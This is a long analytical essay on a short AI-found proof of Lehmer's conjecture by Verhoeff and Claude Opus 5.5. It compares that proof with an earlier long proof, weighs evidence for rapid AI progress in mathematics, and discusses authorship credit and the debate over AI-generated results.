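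Verhoeff reports that the long proof needed a large case analysis and several sizable finite certificates, but he doesn't list the edges it prescribed. A finite certificate is an explicit object, such as a list of words that form a cycle, that settles a case the general argument doesn't cover. Small signatures probably produce some of these cases, because they offer few edges to choose from.

He also writes that "no availability hypothesis, counting condition, or finite search remains" in the new proof, which suggests that the old proof had all three. An availability hypothesis is presumably an assumption that the edges needed for merging are present. Verhoeff faults Opperman's thesis on this point.

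### Side by side

The page counts and line counts come from Verhoeff's paper and from IO+. The Dutch article by Baijens gives the same figures as IO+.

| | Long proof | Short proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | about 150 (IO+) or almost 200 (Verhoeff) | fewer than 30 |
| Lines of Lean | more than 100,000 | about 35,000 (IO+) or 37,700 (Verhoeff) |
| Central idea | split the words by their last colors, fix the connecting edges, then build cycles that contain them | split the words into hypercubes and join their cycles with stitches |
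| Case analysis | large | six cases for the free words, five for signatures with one odd count |
| Finite certificates | several, of considerable size | two cycles, of 28 and 84 words |
| Human part | close collaboration between Verhoeff and the models | people set the brief and judged the result; the model found both central ideas |
| Time | about half a year | hours for the ideas, about a week for the paper |

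### Do the counts compare like with like?

One source puts the long proof at 150 pages and the other at almost 200, and neither explains the difference. The counts may come from different drafts or layouts. By either count, the long proof has at least five times as many pages as the short one.

The short proof's page count covers the whole paper, including the history of the problem, the notes on AI, the references and the appendices. The definitions and the proof take about 17 pages. Verhoeff calls the long proof "almost 200 pages of dense mathematics", which sounds like a count of the argument alone, but he doesn't say what else those pages contained.

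However, the short paper cites Stachowiak's theorem without proving it. Adding his eight-page article would still bring the total to fewer than 40 pages.

It is unclear whether the long proof also took this theorem as given. If it did, the theorem's statement alone may not have been enough, because fixing the edges in advance requires examining Stachowiak's construction or finding other cycles. Some of the extra length may come from this work.

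The Lean totals are harder to interpret. By Verhoeff's count, the long version has at least 2.7 times as many lines as the short one, a much smaller ratio than for the pages. But the hypercube package, which contains the new argument, makes up only about 10,800 of the short version's lines. The rest covers Stachowiak's theorem, the bridges and supporting material.

Verhoeff doesn't give this breakdown for the long version. If it includes the same roughly 27,000 lines of surrounding material, the long argument itself takes at least 73,000 lines, nearly seven times as many as the new one. If it includes none of that material, the long argument is more than nine times as long. Some of the library may come from the long proof, in which case both totals count those lines.

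Line counts also depend on who writes the code. Aristotle's proofs can be longer than necessary, and Verhoeff doesn't say whether Aristotle also wrote the older version.

The short proof seems to be shorter because it has fewer steps, not because it leaves more of them to the reader. If it skipped many steps, its Lean version would need unusually many lines for each page of text. By a rough calculation, the hypercube package has about 600 lines per page of definitions and proof, while the long version has at least 500 to 670, depending on which page count is right. This suggests that the two proofs spell out their steps in about the same detail.

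### In what sense is the short proof clearer?

Verhoeff sums up the contrast as "one idea about a representation against months of case analysis". For the dancers' signature, the 2017 cover has six loops. Three of them have four words each and are already squares. The other three have 24 words each, and the new proof covers the words of each with two squares and two cubes. The new proof therefore starts with 15 cycles instead of six and requires more merging.

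The extra merging is worthwhile because the pieces are simple. Each loop of 24 words relies on a path from Stachowiak's theorem, and the path's edges are hard to control. Hypercubes avoid this difficulty when every count is even.

When one count is odd, the long proof first fixes the connecting edges and then looks for cycles that contain them. The short proof instead starts with Stachowiak's cycles, unchanged, and fits the all-even cycle to them.

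The hypercubes also explain why the stutters are exceptional, since each stutter is a hypercube of dimension zero. Ruskey's pairing shows that the stutters account for the surplus of even words, but it doesn't indicate how to build a route through the other words.

Every flip changes a word's parity, so a hypercube of dimension one or more has equally many even and odd words. A stutter is a single even word with no odd word to balance it. Ruskey's pairing flips the leftmost mixed domino, which means moving along one direction of the hypercube.

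When all counts are even, every hypercube has a cycle unless it is a single word. The hypercubes without a cycle are then exactly the ones that cause the surplus, so the same division of the words explains both why a perfect route fails and how to build the best substitute. But it does not prove that the detours have to lead to the stutters.

The picture is less tidy when one color has an odd count, because some non-stutters then lie in one-dimensional hypercubes, which also have no cycle. Most of the gain in clarity therefore comes when every color has an even count.

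### What the two routes share

The central ideas of the two proofs differ, and in that respect IO+ is right that the new proof is not an abridged version of the old one. But the proofs have much in common. Both work with the non-stutter graph, because of Verhoeff's 2017 reduction. Both merge cycles by exchanging parallel edges, as Stachowiak did in 1992. Both split words by their last color, though the short proof does so only when one count is odd.

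All of these shared parts were published before the long proof existed. Verhoeff's 2017 cover is closer to the short proof. The hypercubes divide the cover's loops into smaller pieces, and the lemma that links the hypercubes starts by sorting words by their last domino, as the cover does.

### Are second proofs shorter anyway?

A shorter second proof may be unremarkable, because the first person to prove a theorem is glad to find any proof, and later authors can look for a better one. The middle levels theorem, a result about Hamiltonian cycles in a graph of bit strings, is a good test of this idea because people found both of its proofs without AI models like Claude.

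The theorem is about a graph whose points are the strings of 2n + 1 bits in which either n or n + 1 of the bits are 1, with two strings linked if they differ in one bit. It states that this graph has a Hamiltonian cycle for every n ≥ 1. For n = 1, the cycle is 001, 011, 010, 110, 100, 101 and back to 001. The problem was open for about 30 years, and Knuth lists it as exercise 56 in the section of his book where Lehmer's problem is exercise 53. Before the proof, computers had checked the cases up to n = 19, where the graph has more than 137 billion points.

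*Proof of the middle levels conjecture* (Mütze, 2014) solved the problem with an argument that Gregor and colleagues describe as "long and technical (40 pages)". Their own 13-page paper, which has Mütze as one of its three authors, followed three and a half years later.

The second proof uses the same plan as the first. Mütze covered the graph with separate cycles, showed that they correspond to plane trees (tree diagrams drawn on a flat surface), and joined the cycles by local changes. This reduced the problem to showing that any tree can be turned into any other by a few simple moves.

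The main change was in the description of the cycles. Mütze built them by induction, in a way that made most versions of the construction hard to analyze. Gregor and colleagues instead obtained them from two explicit rules, published in 1988, that each match the strings with n ones to the strings with n + 1 ones. This let them write down which bit changes at each step. The final argument about trees, which Mütze had called rather technical, shrank to a paragraph. Gregor and colleagues also drew on a related paper that Mütze had written with two other colleagues.

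The objection is partly right. People shortened a comparable proof to a third of its length without AI, and they did it in a similar way. Both second proofs replaced cycles that were hard to control with cycles whose edges one can write down. The ratio for Lehmer's conjecture is larger, but the comparison is not quite fair because Mütze's 40 pages are a finished paper, while the long proof of Lehmer's conjecture never went through publication. Verhoeff might have cut it considerably if he had prepared it for a journal.

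The objection does not explain why the short proof came so quickly. The second proof of the middle levels theorem came three and a half years after the first, while the short proof of Lehmer's conjecture followed the long one within weeks. Elapsed time is only a rough measure of effort, because Mütze and his coauthors also worked on other problems in those years. Even so, a few hours is very little time to find the central ideas.

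The two cases also differ in how much the second proof drew on the first. Mütze knew his own argument well enough to see which parts to replace. Opus 5.5 probably had some account of what had failed on the long route, but the idea it contributed was not part of that route. The short proof draws more on Verhoeff's 2017 paper, which had already proposed covering the non-stutters with cycles and merging them. As a source for the later proof, the 2017 paper was the counterpart of Mütze's first proof, except that it did not carry out the merging.

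## Why did Verhoeff see rapid progress in this, and does the evidence bear him out?

Verhoeff told IO+ that the short proof shows AI models' mathematical abilities advancing "at a remarkable pace". In March 2026 he had asked a model to solve the problem from scratch and got nothing useful. In September Claude Opus 5.5 found the ideas for a proof within hours. Other evidence from 2026 supports his view, but his own two attempts are weaker evidence than they seem because more than the model changed between them.

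### Verhoeff's timeline

| When | Verhoeff's judgment | Model |
|---|---|---|
| about spring 2024 | like a child at research-level mathematics | unknown |
| December 2025 | still making very basic mistakes | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 |
| March 2026 | nothing useful when he asked for a solution from scratch | unknown |
| by May 2026 | a mature understanding, able to act as an advanced assistant | Claude Opus 4.7 |
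| September 2026 | solved the problem autonomously | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The comparison with a child comes from the acknowledgments of Verhoeff's paper, and the other judgments from his remarks in IO+. He doesn't say what he asked the models in 2024 or in December 2025, so only March and September can be compared on the same problem.

Others saw AI in much the same way in 2024. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer support and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, took six months off that year to do mathematics. He believed he was "still better at mathematics than an AI is" and wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own.

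Verhoeff's remark about December concerns a new model, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025. But he compares it with another company's models, so his timeline doesn't follow a single series of models.

### Which model failed in March?

Verhoeff's acknowledgments date Opus 4.7 to March, but it was released on April 16, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) and *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. This discrepancy makes it harder to tell which model failed.

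If Verhoeff made his attempt in March, he could not have used the public version of Opus 4.7. The newest public Opus model then was Opus 4.6, released in early February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5. If he made the attempt when Opus 4.7 came out, the model that failed would be the one he was praising by May. That is possible, because a model can help with a proof without being able to find one alone. But Verhoeff gives March in both accounts, so he more likely has the month right and the model wrong.

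Axios also reports that Anthropic admitted Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos, a model it had not released to the public because of safety concerns. Verhoeff's timeline therefore records when abilities reached the public, which may be some time after they first existed. If a company holds back a strong model and later sells something similar, its customers see a sudden jump that its researchers saw months earlier.

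### Who said "grandmaster"?

The phrase "from servant to grandmaster" comes from IO+'s headline. IO+ adapted its report from a press release by Eindhoven University of Technology. The university's own Dutch headline has "van assistent tot grootmeester" (from assistant to grandmaster), and Baijens uses the same words. The Dutch version of IO+'s report has "van knecht tot grootmeester", where a *knecht* is a servant or farmhand, so the editors at IO+ seem to have changed "assistant" to "servant".

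The university's headline uses the words "servant" and "grandmaster", but neither appears in Verhoeff's published quotations. "Servant" is probably based on his description of Opus 4.7 as an assistant, while "grandmaster" is probably the press office's word. "Grandmaster" also overstates his claim, since a chess player earns that title through results in many games and Verhoeff is talking about one problem.

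### The case for rapid progress

The contrast between March and September is persuasive because the problem and the person stayed the same. Nobody had published a proof, so Opus 5.5 could not have succeeded by recalling one. Lean confirms that the proof is valid, so judging it a success doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model.

Verhoeff was also a good judge of both attempts. He had published on the problem in 2017, so he would have recognized a promising idea in March. He hadn't picked the problem to suit AI, and he had doubted that the models could do mathematics at all.

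From spring to early September, the models helped Verhoeff reach a complete proof, but slowly and with his close involvement. Within about half a year, AI went from being no use alone on this problem to being a useful collaborator, and then to finding the central ideas itself.

### What else changed by September

The model had a new brief in September, and a prompt's wording can affect results even when it contains no mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind worked with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs and improves them over many generations. For a few months they tried it on a new problem every day or two. Gómez-Serrano reports that it worked better when their prompts included some encouragement. The September brief went further by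 telling the model what kind of idea to look for.

The number of attempts probably changed as well. Verhoeff credits "a multi-agent proof effort" with both finding and developing the hypercube proof, so several copies of the model may have been working before the ideas appeared. He mentions no agents when discussing March.

A single try can be misleading. According to NDTV, an Indian news outlet, the Polish mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki spent nearly 20 years designing a problem whose solution takes 13 pages of detailed reasoning, and GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts. Someone who had tried only once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

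If a model has a 1 in 11 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 independent attempts have a probability of 1 − (10/11)²⁰, or about 85%, of producing at least one solution. The real gain would be smaller because copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. Still, a model could fail in one conversation and a team of its copies could succeed, even if the model had not improved.

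By September the project also had a finished proof and half a year of failed approaches to draw on, and people often find a shorter proof once they have a first one. *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) is an example from a similar problem. Its author had already proved the theorem and asked GPT-5.5 Pro, a model from the spring of 2026, for a shorter argument. The model proposed the splitting idea that the new proof needed, along with a claim that was too general. A counterexample then led to a narrower condition.

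That paper dates from June, between Verhoeff's two attempts. It suggests that models could already supply a key idea for a shorter proof, although the author had told GPT-5.5 Pro which technique to use and the model's proposal needed correction. The September brief for Lehmer's problem did not specify a technique.

Finally, Lehmer's problem is one case, and the public heard about it because the model succeeded. Verhoeff chose the problem before he knew the result, which counts in his favor. But a university has little reason to announce that a model failed in March and again in September. If 50 mathematicians had gone back to their unsolved problems that month and only one had succeeded, the same news report could have appeared. To estimate how fast AI is improving, one would need to know about the failed attempts too.

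### What a rerun would show

The two attempts fill only two of the four boxes in this table:

| | The March request | The September brief, with agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model from March | failed | no reported attempt |
| Opus 5.5 | no clear report | succeeded |

Running the September brief on the March model would show whether the newer model made the difference, provided both models had the same notes, number of agents and amount of computing. If the March model failed in, say, 20 separate runs while Opus 5.5 usually succeeded, the improvement would have to come from the model. If the March model also found the hypercubes, the brief or the agents would explain the success, and the contrast between March and September would be little evidence of progress in the models.

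Older models are better suited to such a test because their training ended before Verhoeff posted his paper. Without web search, they have no access to the proof. Models trained from now on may have it in their training data.

Bakker's request to Opus 5.5 may belong in the bottom left box. If he made it without the project's notes and agents, it may have been much like Verhoeff's request in March, which would considerably strengthen the argument that the model was better.

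No source reports that anyone gave the September brief to the Claude models in between, which Verhoeff used on the long route. A success by one of them would still be consistent with rapid progress, but it would mean that Claude had the ability before Verhoeff noticed it.

### Knuth's cycles

Knuth, whose book includes Lehmer's question as an exercise, provides the best comparison. His *Claude's Cycles* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 solved part of another problem about Hamiltonian cycles in late February, shortly before Verhoeff's failed attempt. Knuth had been working on that problem for several weeks.

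The problem concerns a grid of m³ points, each with three coordinates i, j and k between 0 and m − 1. Three arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide the arrows into three sets so that each set forms a single cycle through every point. For m = 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows.

Knuth's friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, and he gave Opus 4.6 the general question. After about an hour and 31 rounds of exploration, the model produced a rule that worked for odd m. For the first of the three cycles, let s be the remainder when one divides i + j + k by m. The rule is then:

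- if s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k;
- if s is between 0 and m − 1, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j;
- if s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

For m = 3, the cycle begins 022, 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021, 121. It visits all nine points with i = 0 before i changes. Stappers tested the model's program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works.

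During that hour, Stappers had to restart the model after errors and keep reminding it to record its progress. When he moved on to even m, the model got stuck and eventually could no longer write working programs.

Others then settled the even case within days. Ho Boon Suan obtained a construction for even m ≥ 8 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it that he did not need to edit. Keston Aquino-Michaels found a much simpler construction using GPT and Claude agents together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper on a system that runs many agents on long mathematical problems, also reports a simpler construction from a multi-agent search. A computer confirmed it up to m = 2,000 before anyone had a general proof.

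This history makes Verhoeff's account of early 2026 look a little too bleak. He says advanced models couldn't do serious mathematics the previous December, but less than three months later a public model solved the odd case of an open problem, and by March 6 another had proved the even case. The failure on Lehmer's conjecture in March therefore doesn't show that AI in general could do nothing useful with Hamiltonian cycles.

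However, Knuth's problem was easier for a model to explore. The rule has few cases, and a program can test each guess immediately. The problem also has many solutions. Knuth counted 760 of the same simple type that work for every odd m. A proof of Lehmer's conjecture has to cover signatures with any number of colors, and a route that works for small examples may not show how to handle the rest.

The division of labor also changed. Opus 4.6 found a rule and left the proof to Knuth, while Opus 5.5 found the construction for Lehmer's problem and developed the proof. This is the kind of progress Verhoeff describes, although the problems differ. But one failed attempt in March is a poor measure of what AI could do then, because AI solved the even case within a week of getting stuck on it, when other people tried other models and methods.

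### Scores on a fixed set of problems

Benchmarks show failures as well as successes, because their makers choose the questions before the models try them. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%.

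Epoch AI revised the problems between those dates, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But scores on the revised version alone show a similar improvement over the same half year as Verhoeff's two attempts. Epoch AI lists 59% for OpenAI's model of March 5, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

On the same list, Anthropic's model from February scored only 27%, less than half of OpenAI's score. If Verhoeff used that Claude model for his attempt in March, he was not using the strongest public model for this kind of mathematics, and part of the contrast with September comes from his choice of company.

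Opus 4.7 scored 32%, five points more than Anthropic's February model, which is a small gain compared with the change Verhoeff noticed by May. He may have been responding to something the test doesn't measure, such as how well a model discusses an unfinished argument. He had also spent more time working with the models by then and may have learned to use them better.

Epoch AI ranked Opus 4.7 third of 176 models on its general index when it came out, but the model has since fallen to 30th of 240.

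FrontierMath is also an imperfect comparison. Its problems have already been solved, and a model only has to give the right answer, whereas Verhoeff needed a proof of a conjecture that might have been false.

### Famous open problems

Results on open problems fill that gap. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the change to about mid-May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. This agrees with Verhoeff's impression that things were different by May.

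On May 20, OpenAI announced a result on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the most pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, and OpenAI's model disproved this. According to the South African site Stuff, it was a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics. Within days, the mathematician Will Sawin used the same line of reasoning to get a better result.

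In July, Alpöge, who later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, used a model from the Fable family to disprove the almost 90-year-old Jacobian conjecture, as The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports. The conjecture states that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. The model found such a map for which this is false.

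These are also successes, but selective reporting is less of a concern with problems this famous. There are few of them, they resisted experts for decades, and nobody could have found these two by searching through thousands of obscure questions for one that a model happened to solve.

The Jacobian result also complicates Verhoeff's account, because he was making slow progress on Lehmer's conjecture with models that included Fable 5. Alpöge may have had a stronger version or far more computing power. The tasks also differ, since one formula is enough to disprove a conjecture, while Verhoeff needed an argument that covered infinitely many signatures. A model's release date alone doesn't determine what someone can do with it.

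### How much of the change was the model?

Verhoeff is right that AI's mathematical abilities advanced quickly in 2026, but the benchmark and the famous problems are better evidence for this than his own experience. His case is a detailed example of a commercially available model finding a short proof in a field where he could judge the result. It doesn't show how fast AI improved, because it consists of one failure and one success under different conditions.

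Better models are probably still the main reason results were better in September than in March. Scores on difficult problems rose so much over those months that the improvement is unlikely to have played only a small part here. The September brief also did not contain the idea that made the proof short.

Early in September, Verhoeff was still completing the long proof with models up to Fable 5.1, and by the end of the month he had the short one from Opus 5.5. Anthropic rates those two models as about equal on most work, so it is doubtful that a sudden jump in ability explains the short proof, unless Opus 5.5 is much better at this kind of mathematics than its general rating suggests. The new brief and the fresh start may explain more. Fable 5.1, or even a model from earlier in the summer, might have found the hypercubes if asked in the same way.

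## Who gets the credit, and what does Verhoeff think should change?

Verhoeff is the only named author, although he writes that Claude Opus 5.5 found both of the paper's central ideas. The byline identifies him as responsible for the proof, but it could mislead readers about who discovered it.

### The authorship note

In a note on authorship at the end of the paper, Verhoeff calls himself the "lead author", although he has no coauthors, and takes responsibility for the contents. He then lists what each of the three AI systems contributed: Opus 5.5, Aristotle and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

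The case for this arrangement is that authors make a promise when they sign a paper. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton writes in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that this promise means authors should understand the argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. They also give talks and answer colleagues' questions.

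Opus 5.5 could probably answer questions about the proof, but nobody can hold a model to account for a mistake. Verhoeff can take responsibility for the proof. He is also able to judge it, since he has published on the problem since 2017 and the proof starts from his own reduction.

The case against it is about credit. If Verhoeff had set the problem for a student who found both ideas in an afternoon, he could not decently have published the proof under his name alone and described the student's part in a note. Later papers will also cite "Verhoeff, 2026", and their readers will assume that he found the argument. His introduction describes what the model did, but many people read only the abstract, which mentions Python and Lean and leaves out AI.

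Unlike a student, a model doesn't need credit to build a career, so leaving Claude off the byline doesn't wrong anyone the way leaving off a student would. But universities and prize committees also use credit to judge who is good at finding proofs, and a byline like this one would mislead them if its author were less candid than Verhoeff. One sentence about Opus 5.5 in the abstract would solve most of the problem without anyone having to decide whether a model can be an author.

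### How others sign

A byline can also name a company or the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an October 2026 announcement of new results, names only the company as author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for a human to be responsible for every result.

Naming the model as an author would most accurately show where the ideas came from, but it would also advertise a product and wouldn't show who checked the work. Naming a company identifies an institution that can answer for errors but hides the individuals. Naming only humans keeps a person responsible but leaves no good way to sign a proof whose main ideas came from a model.

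Verhoeff's paper comes close to the Leiden approach. According to Vels's summary of the declaration, researchers should also say when and how they used AI and cite their sources carefully. The paper names each system and its task, which is more detailed than a general statement that the author used AI.

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) describes checking what authors disclosed about AI in a week of new papers in two fields in September. He also wrote to some of these authors about their duty to report their methods properly.

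In their position paper *AI and Mathematical Research*, the mathematicians Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue that authorship and recognition need rethinking, and that blanket bans on AI could drive its use out of sight. This is a reason to welcome candor like Verhoeff's, since authors would stop writing frank notes if journals treated them as confessions.

The sharper disputes over credit in 2026 were between people. In September OpenAI announced a proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and then adopted their method. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had originally developed the approach the AI used.

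There has been no such quarrel over Lehmer's problem. The person with the strongest earlier claim to it ran the project, and he gave away the credit for the new ideas.

### What should change in teaching and research?

Verhoeff told IO+ that AI is changing mathematics "far more profoundly" than calculators did in the 1970s or computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas, did in the 1980s. He concludes that Eindhoven and other universities must rethink how they teach mathematics and do research, rather than let things take their course.

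His own project supports the comparison. A calculator or computer algebra system carries out operations that its user has chosen, whereas Opus 5.5 chose the approach. But one research project is weak evidence about teaching, and Verhoeff does not say what should change. IO+ quotes no proposal from him for a course, an exam or a research rule, and the future work he lists in his paper is all mathematical.

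The nearest thing to a concrete idea from Eindhoven is an institute that would train mathematics students without AI. Verhoeff's colleague Jim Portegies muses about it in Vox magazine's *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (2026). He sees a fair amount of evidence that people learn better that way, and he expects that employers and other mathematicians would be eager to have the graduates. The idea comes from an interview and has no plan or budget behind it. It also covers only part of what Verhoeff asks for, since most students will work with AI and will have to learn to judge its answers.

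Lehmer's problem shows why it is hard to leave teaching unchanged. Van Duijnhoven and Opperman both worked on it as students, but a student who took it up today could ask a commercial model for a proof. A supervisor could still use the problem for teaching by asking the student to explain, in person, why the induction needs free words or how a shifted stutter forces an edge. That would test whether the student understands a proof but give little practice in finding one.

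Other mathematicians disagree about how worried to be. Vox magazine reports that Piet Lammers of the Sorbonne in Paris is taking on no new doctoral students for now, despite a recent European grant of €1.4 million, because he doesn't know whether they have a future. Jeroen Zuiddam of the Amsterdam research center QuSoft expects AI to let people use parts of mathematics that were previously accessible only to specialists. If that makes mathematics easier to apply, he says, the world may need more mathematicians.

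Verhoeff's experience fits both views. The model did work that a doctoral student might have hoped to do, for a retired mathematician who might otherwise never have finished it.

### OpenAI's "mountain of results"

On October 6, two days before the university announced Verhoeff's proof, OpenAI released an internal model's results on hundreds of open problems. The model was not available to the public. According to OpenAI, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company published the papers in an online repository with rules for revising and citing them, along with Lean versions of many proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

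Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the scale of the release:

| | |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 |
| Papers | 722 |
| Fully solved, by OpenAI's count | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | another 27% |
| With a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn by October 10 | 3 |

Lehmer's conjecture was not among them. Verhoeff told IO+ that he recognized almost nothing on the list and found it "truly esoteric". He asked how such a large number of results advances mathematics, and said he had heard that the papers were not very accessible.

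The first complaint goes too far. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That question is a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, one of the best known in mathematics. Verhoeff may well be right about most of the list, but few specialists in other fields would have recognized Lehmer's conjecture either.

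He makes clear that his second complaint is hearsay, but OpenAI partly concedes it. The company promises better exposition and citations in future releases and says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI.

OpenAI says it wants the results to enable further progress in mathematics, and that testing internal models on such problems helps it build better tools for scientists. It also says that it drew on the advisory group's recommendations in deciding how to publish. The group made those recommendations after a survey with more than 600 replies, and the first is that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, a practice OpenAI defends.

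Verhoeff's project compares well in this respect, since anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5. But Verhoeff published no prompts, while OpenAI published the prompts behind ten of its proofs, which Leech and colleagues criticize as too few.

### A machine's explanation

The argument about OpenAI rests on an older one about what proofs are for. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a joint statement on September 11, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They say a solution becomes valuable as mathematicians discuss it, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until a student can learn it from a textbook, and that companies skip these steps when they rush to announce solutions. More than 8,000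 people had signed the statement by late November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI bedreigt de wiskunde* (2026).

By the medalists' standard, the short proof is the more valuable of Verhoeff's two. The long proof, which Lean had checked, had already shown that the conjecture is true, so a company that counted solved problems would have gained nothing from a second proof. The short proof added an explanation that people can follow, in which the stutters are the hypercubes with no room to move.

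The short proof therefore complicates both sides' arguments. It weakens the view that machines produce answers and leave people to make sense of them, because here the model found the idea that explains the result. But it did so after people asked for a short and elegant proof, which supports the medalists' point that the outcome depends on what people want from the technology. The long proof, which earlier Claude models produced in the same project, is the kind of correct but unwieldy argument that worries the medalists.

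Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister, makes a related complaint in NPO Radio 1's *Robbert Dijkgraaf over wiskundige AI-doorbraak*. He says that getting only the solution is like getting the last line of a thriller instead of the book. Verhoeff's paper does give readers the reasoning as well as the solution, though Verhoeff lost the chance to work out the solution himself.

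Dijkgraaf also calls AI "a very bad colleague" that absorbs everything and gives nobody credit. The paper, however, credits the people who introduced the methods it borrows. He is also worried that one or two companies control the tools. That concern applies to Verhoeff's project because the ideas came from a commercial model, even though the university ran DeepSeek on its own machine.

Walter van Suijlekom, a mathematician at Radboud University in Nijmegen, does more of the work himself. Baijens's *AI en wiskunde* (2026) describes how van Suijlekom had AI search the literature and combine known results into an argument. The AI often took shortcuts when combining results, so he checked its work, added his own ideas, worked out the details by hand and wrote the paper. He wants "very clear agreements" about how mathematicians use AI. If an agreement followed his own practice, few people would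 object to sole authorship. Verhoeff delegated more, including the central ideas, so he has more to explain in his note.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medalists' objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have changed their view of what counts as understanding before, as when they came to accept computer-assisted proofs. He writes that interpreting what an AI system produces may take many people, as some human proofs already do. That defense isn't necessary for the short proof, because one patient reader can work through its 17 pages of definitions and argument.

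Portegies's warning about convincing but false proofs also applies less here, because Lean has checked the theorem. He told Vels in June that reviewers used to rely on authors for correctness and could concentrate on whether a paper was worth publishing. A reviewer of Verhoeff's paper can still concentrate on that after checking that the formal statement is the right one.

In the same interview, Portegies said that breakthroughs often come from a new language or framework that suddenly makes a problem simpler, and that he did not yet see AI delivering this. Three months later, Opus 5.5 did something close to it by finding a way of looking at Lehmer's problem that replaced months of case analysis. The model did not invent a concept, since mathematicians already knew the hypercubes as orbits of a group.
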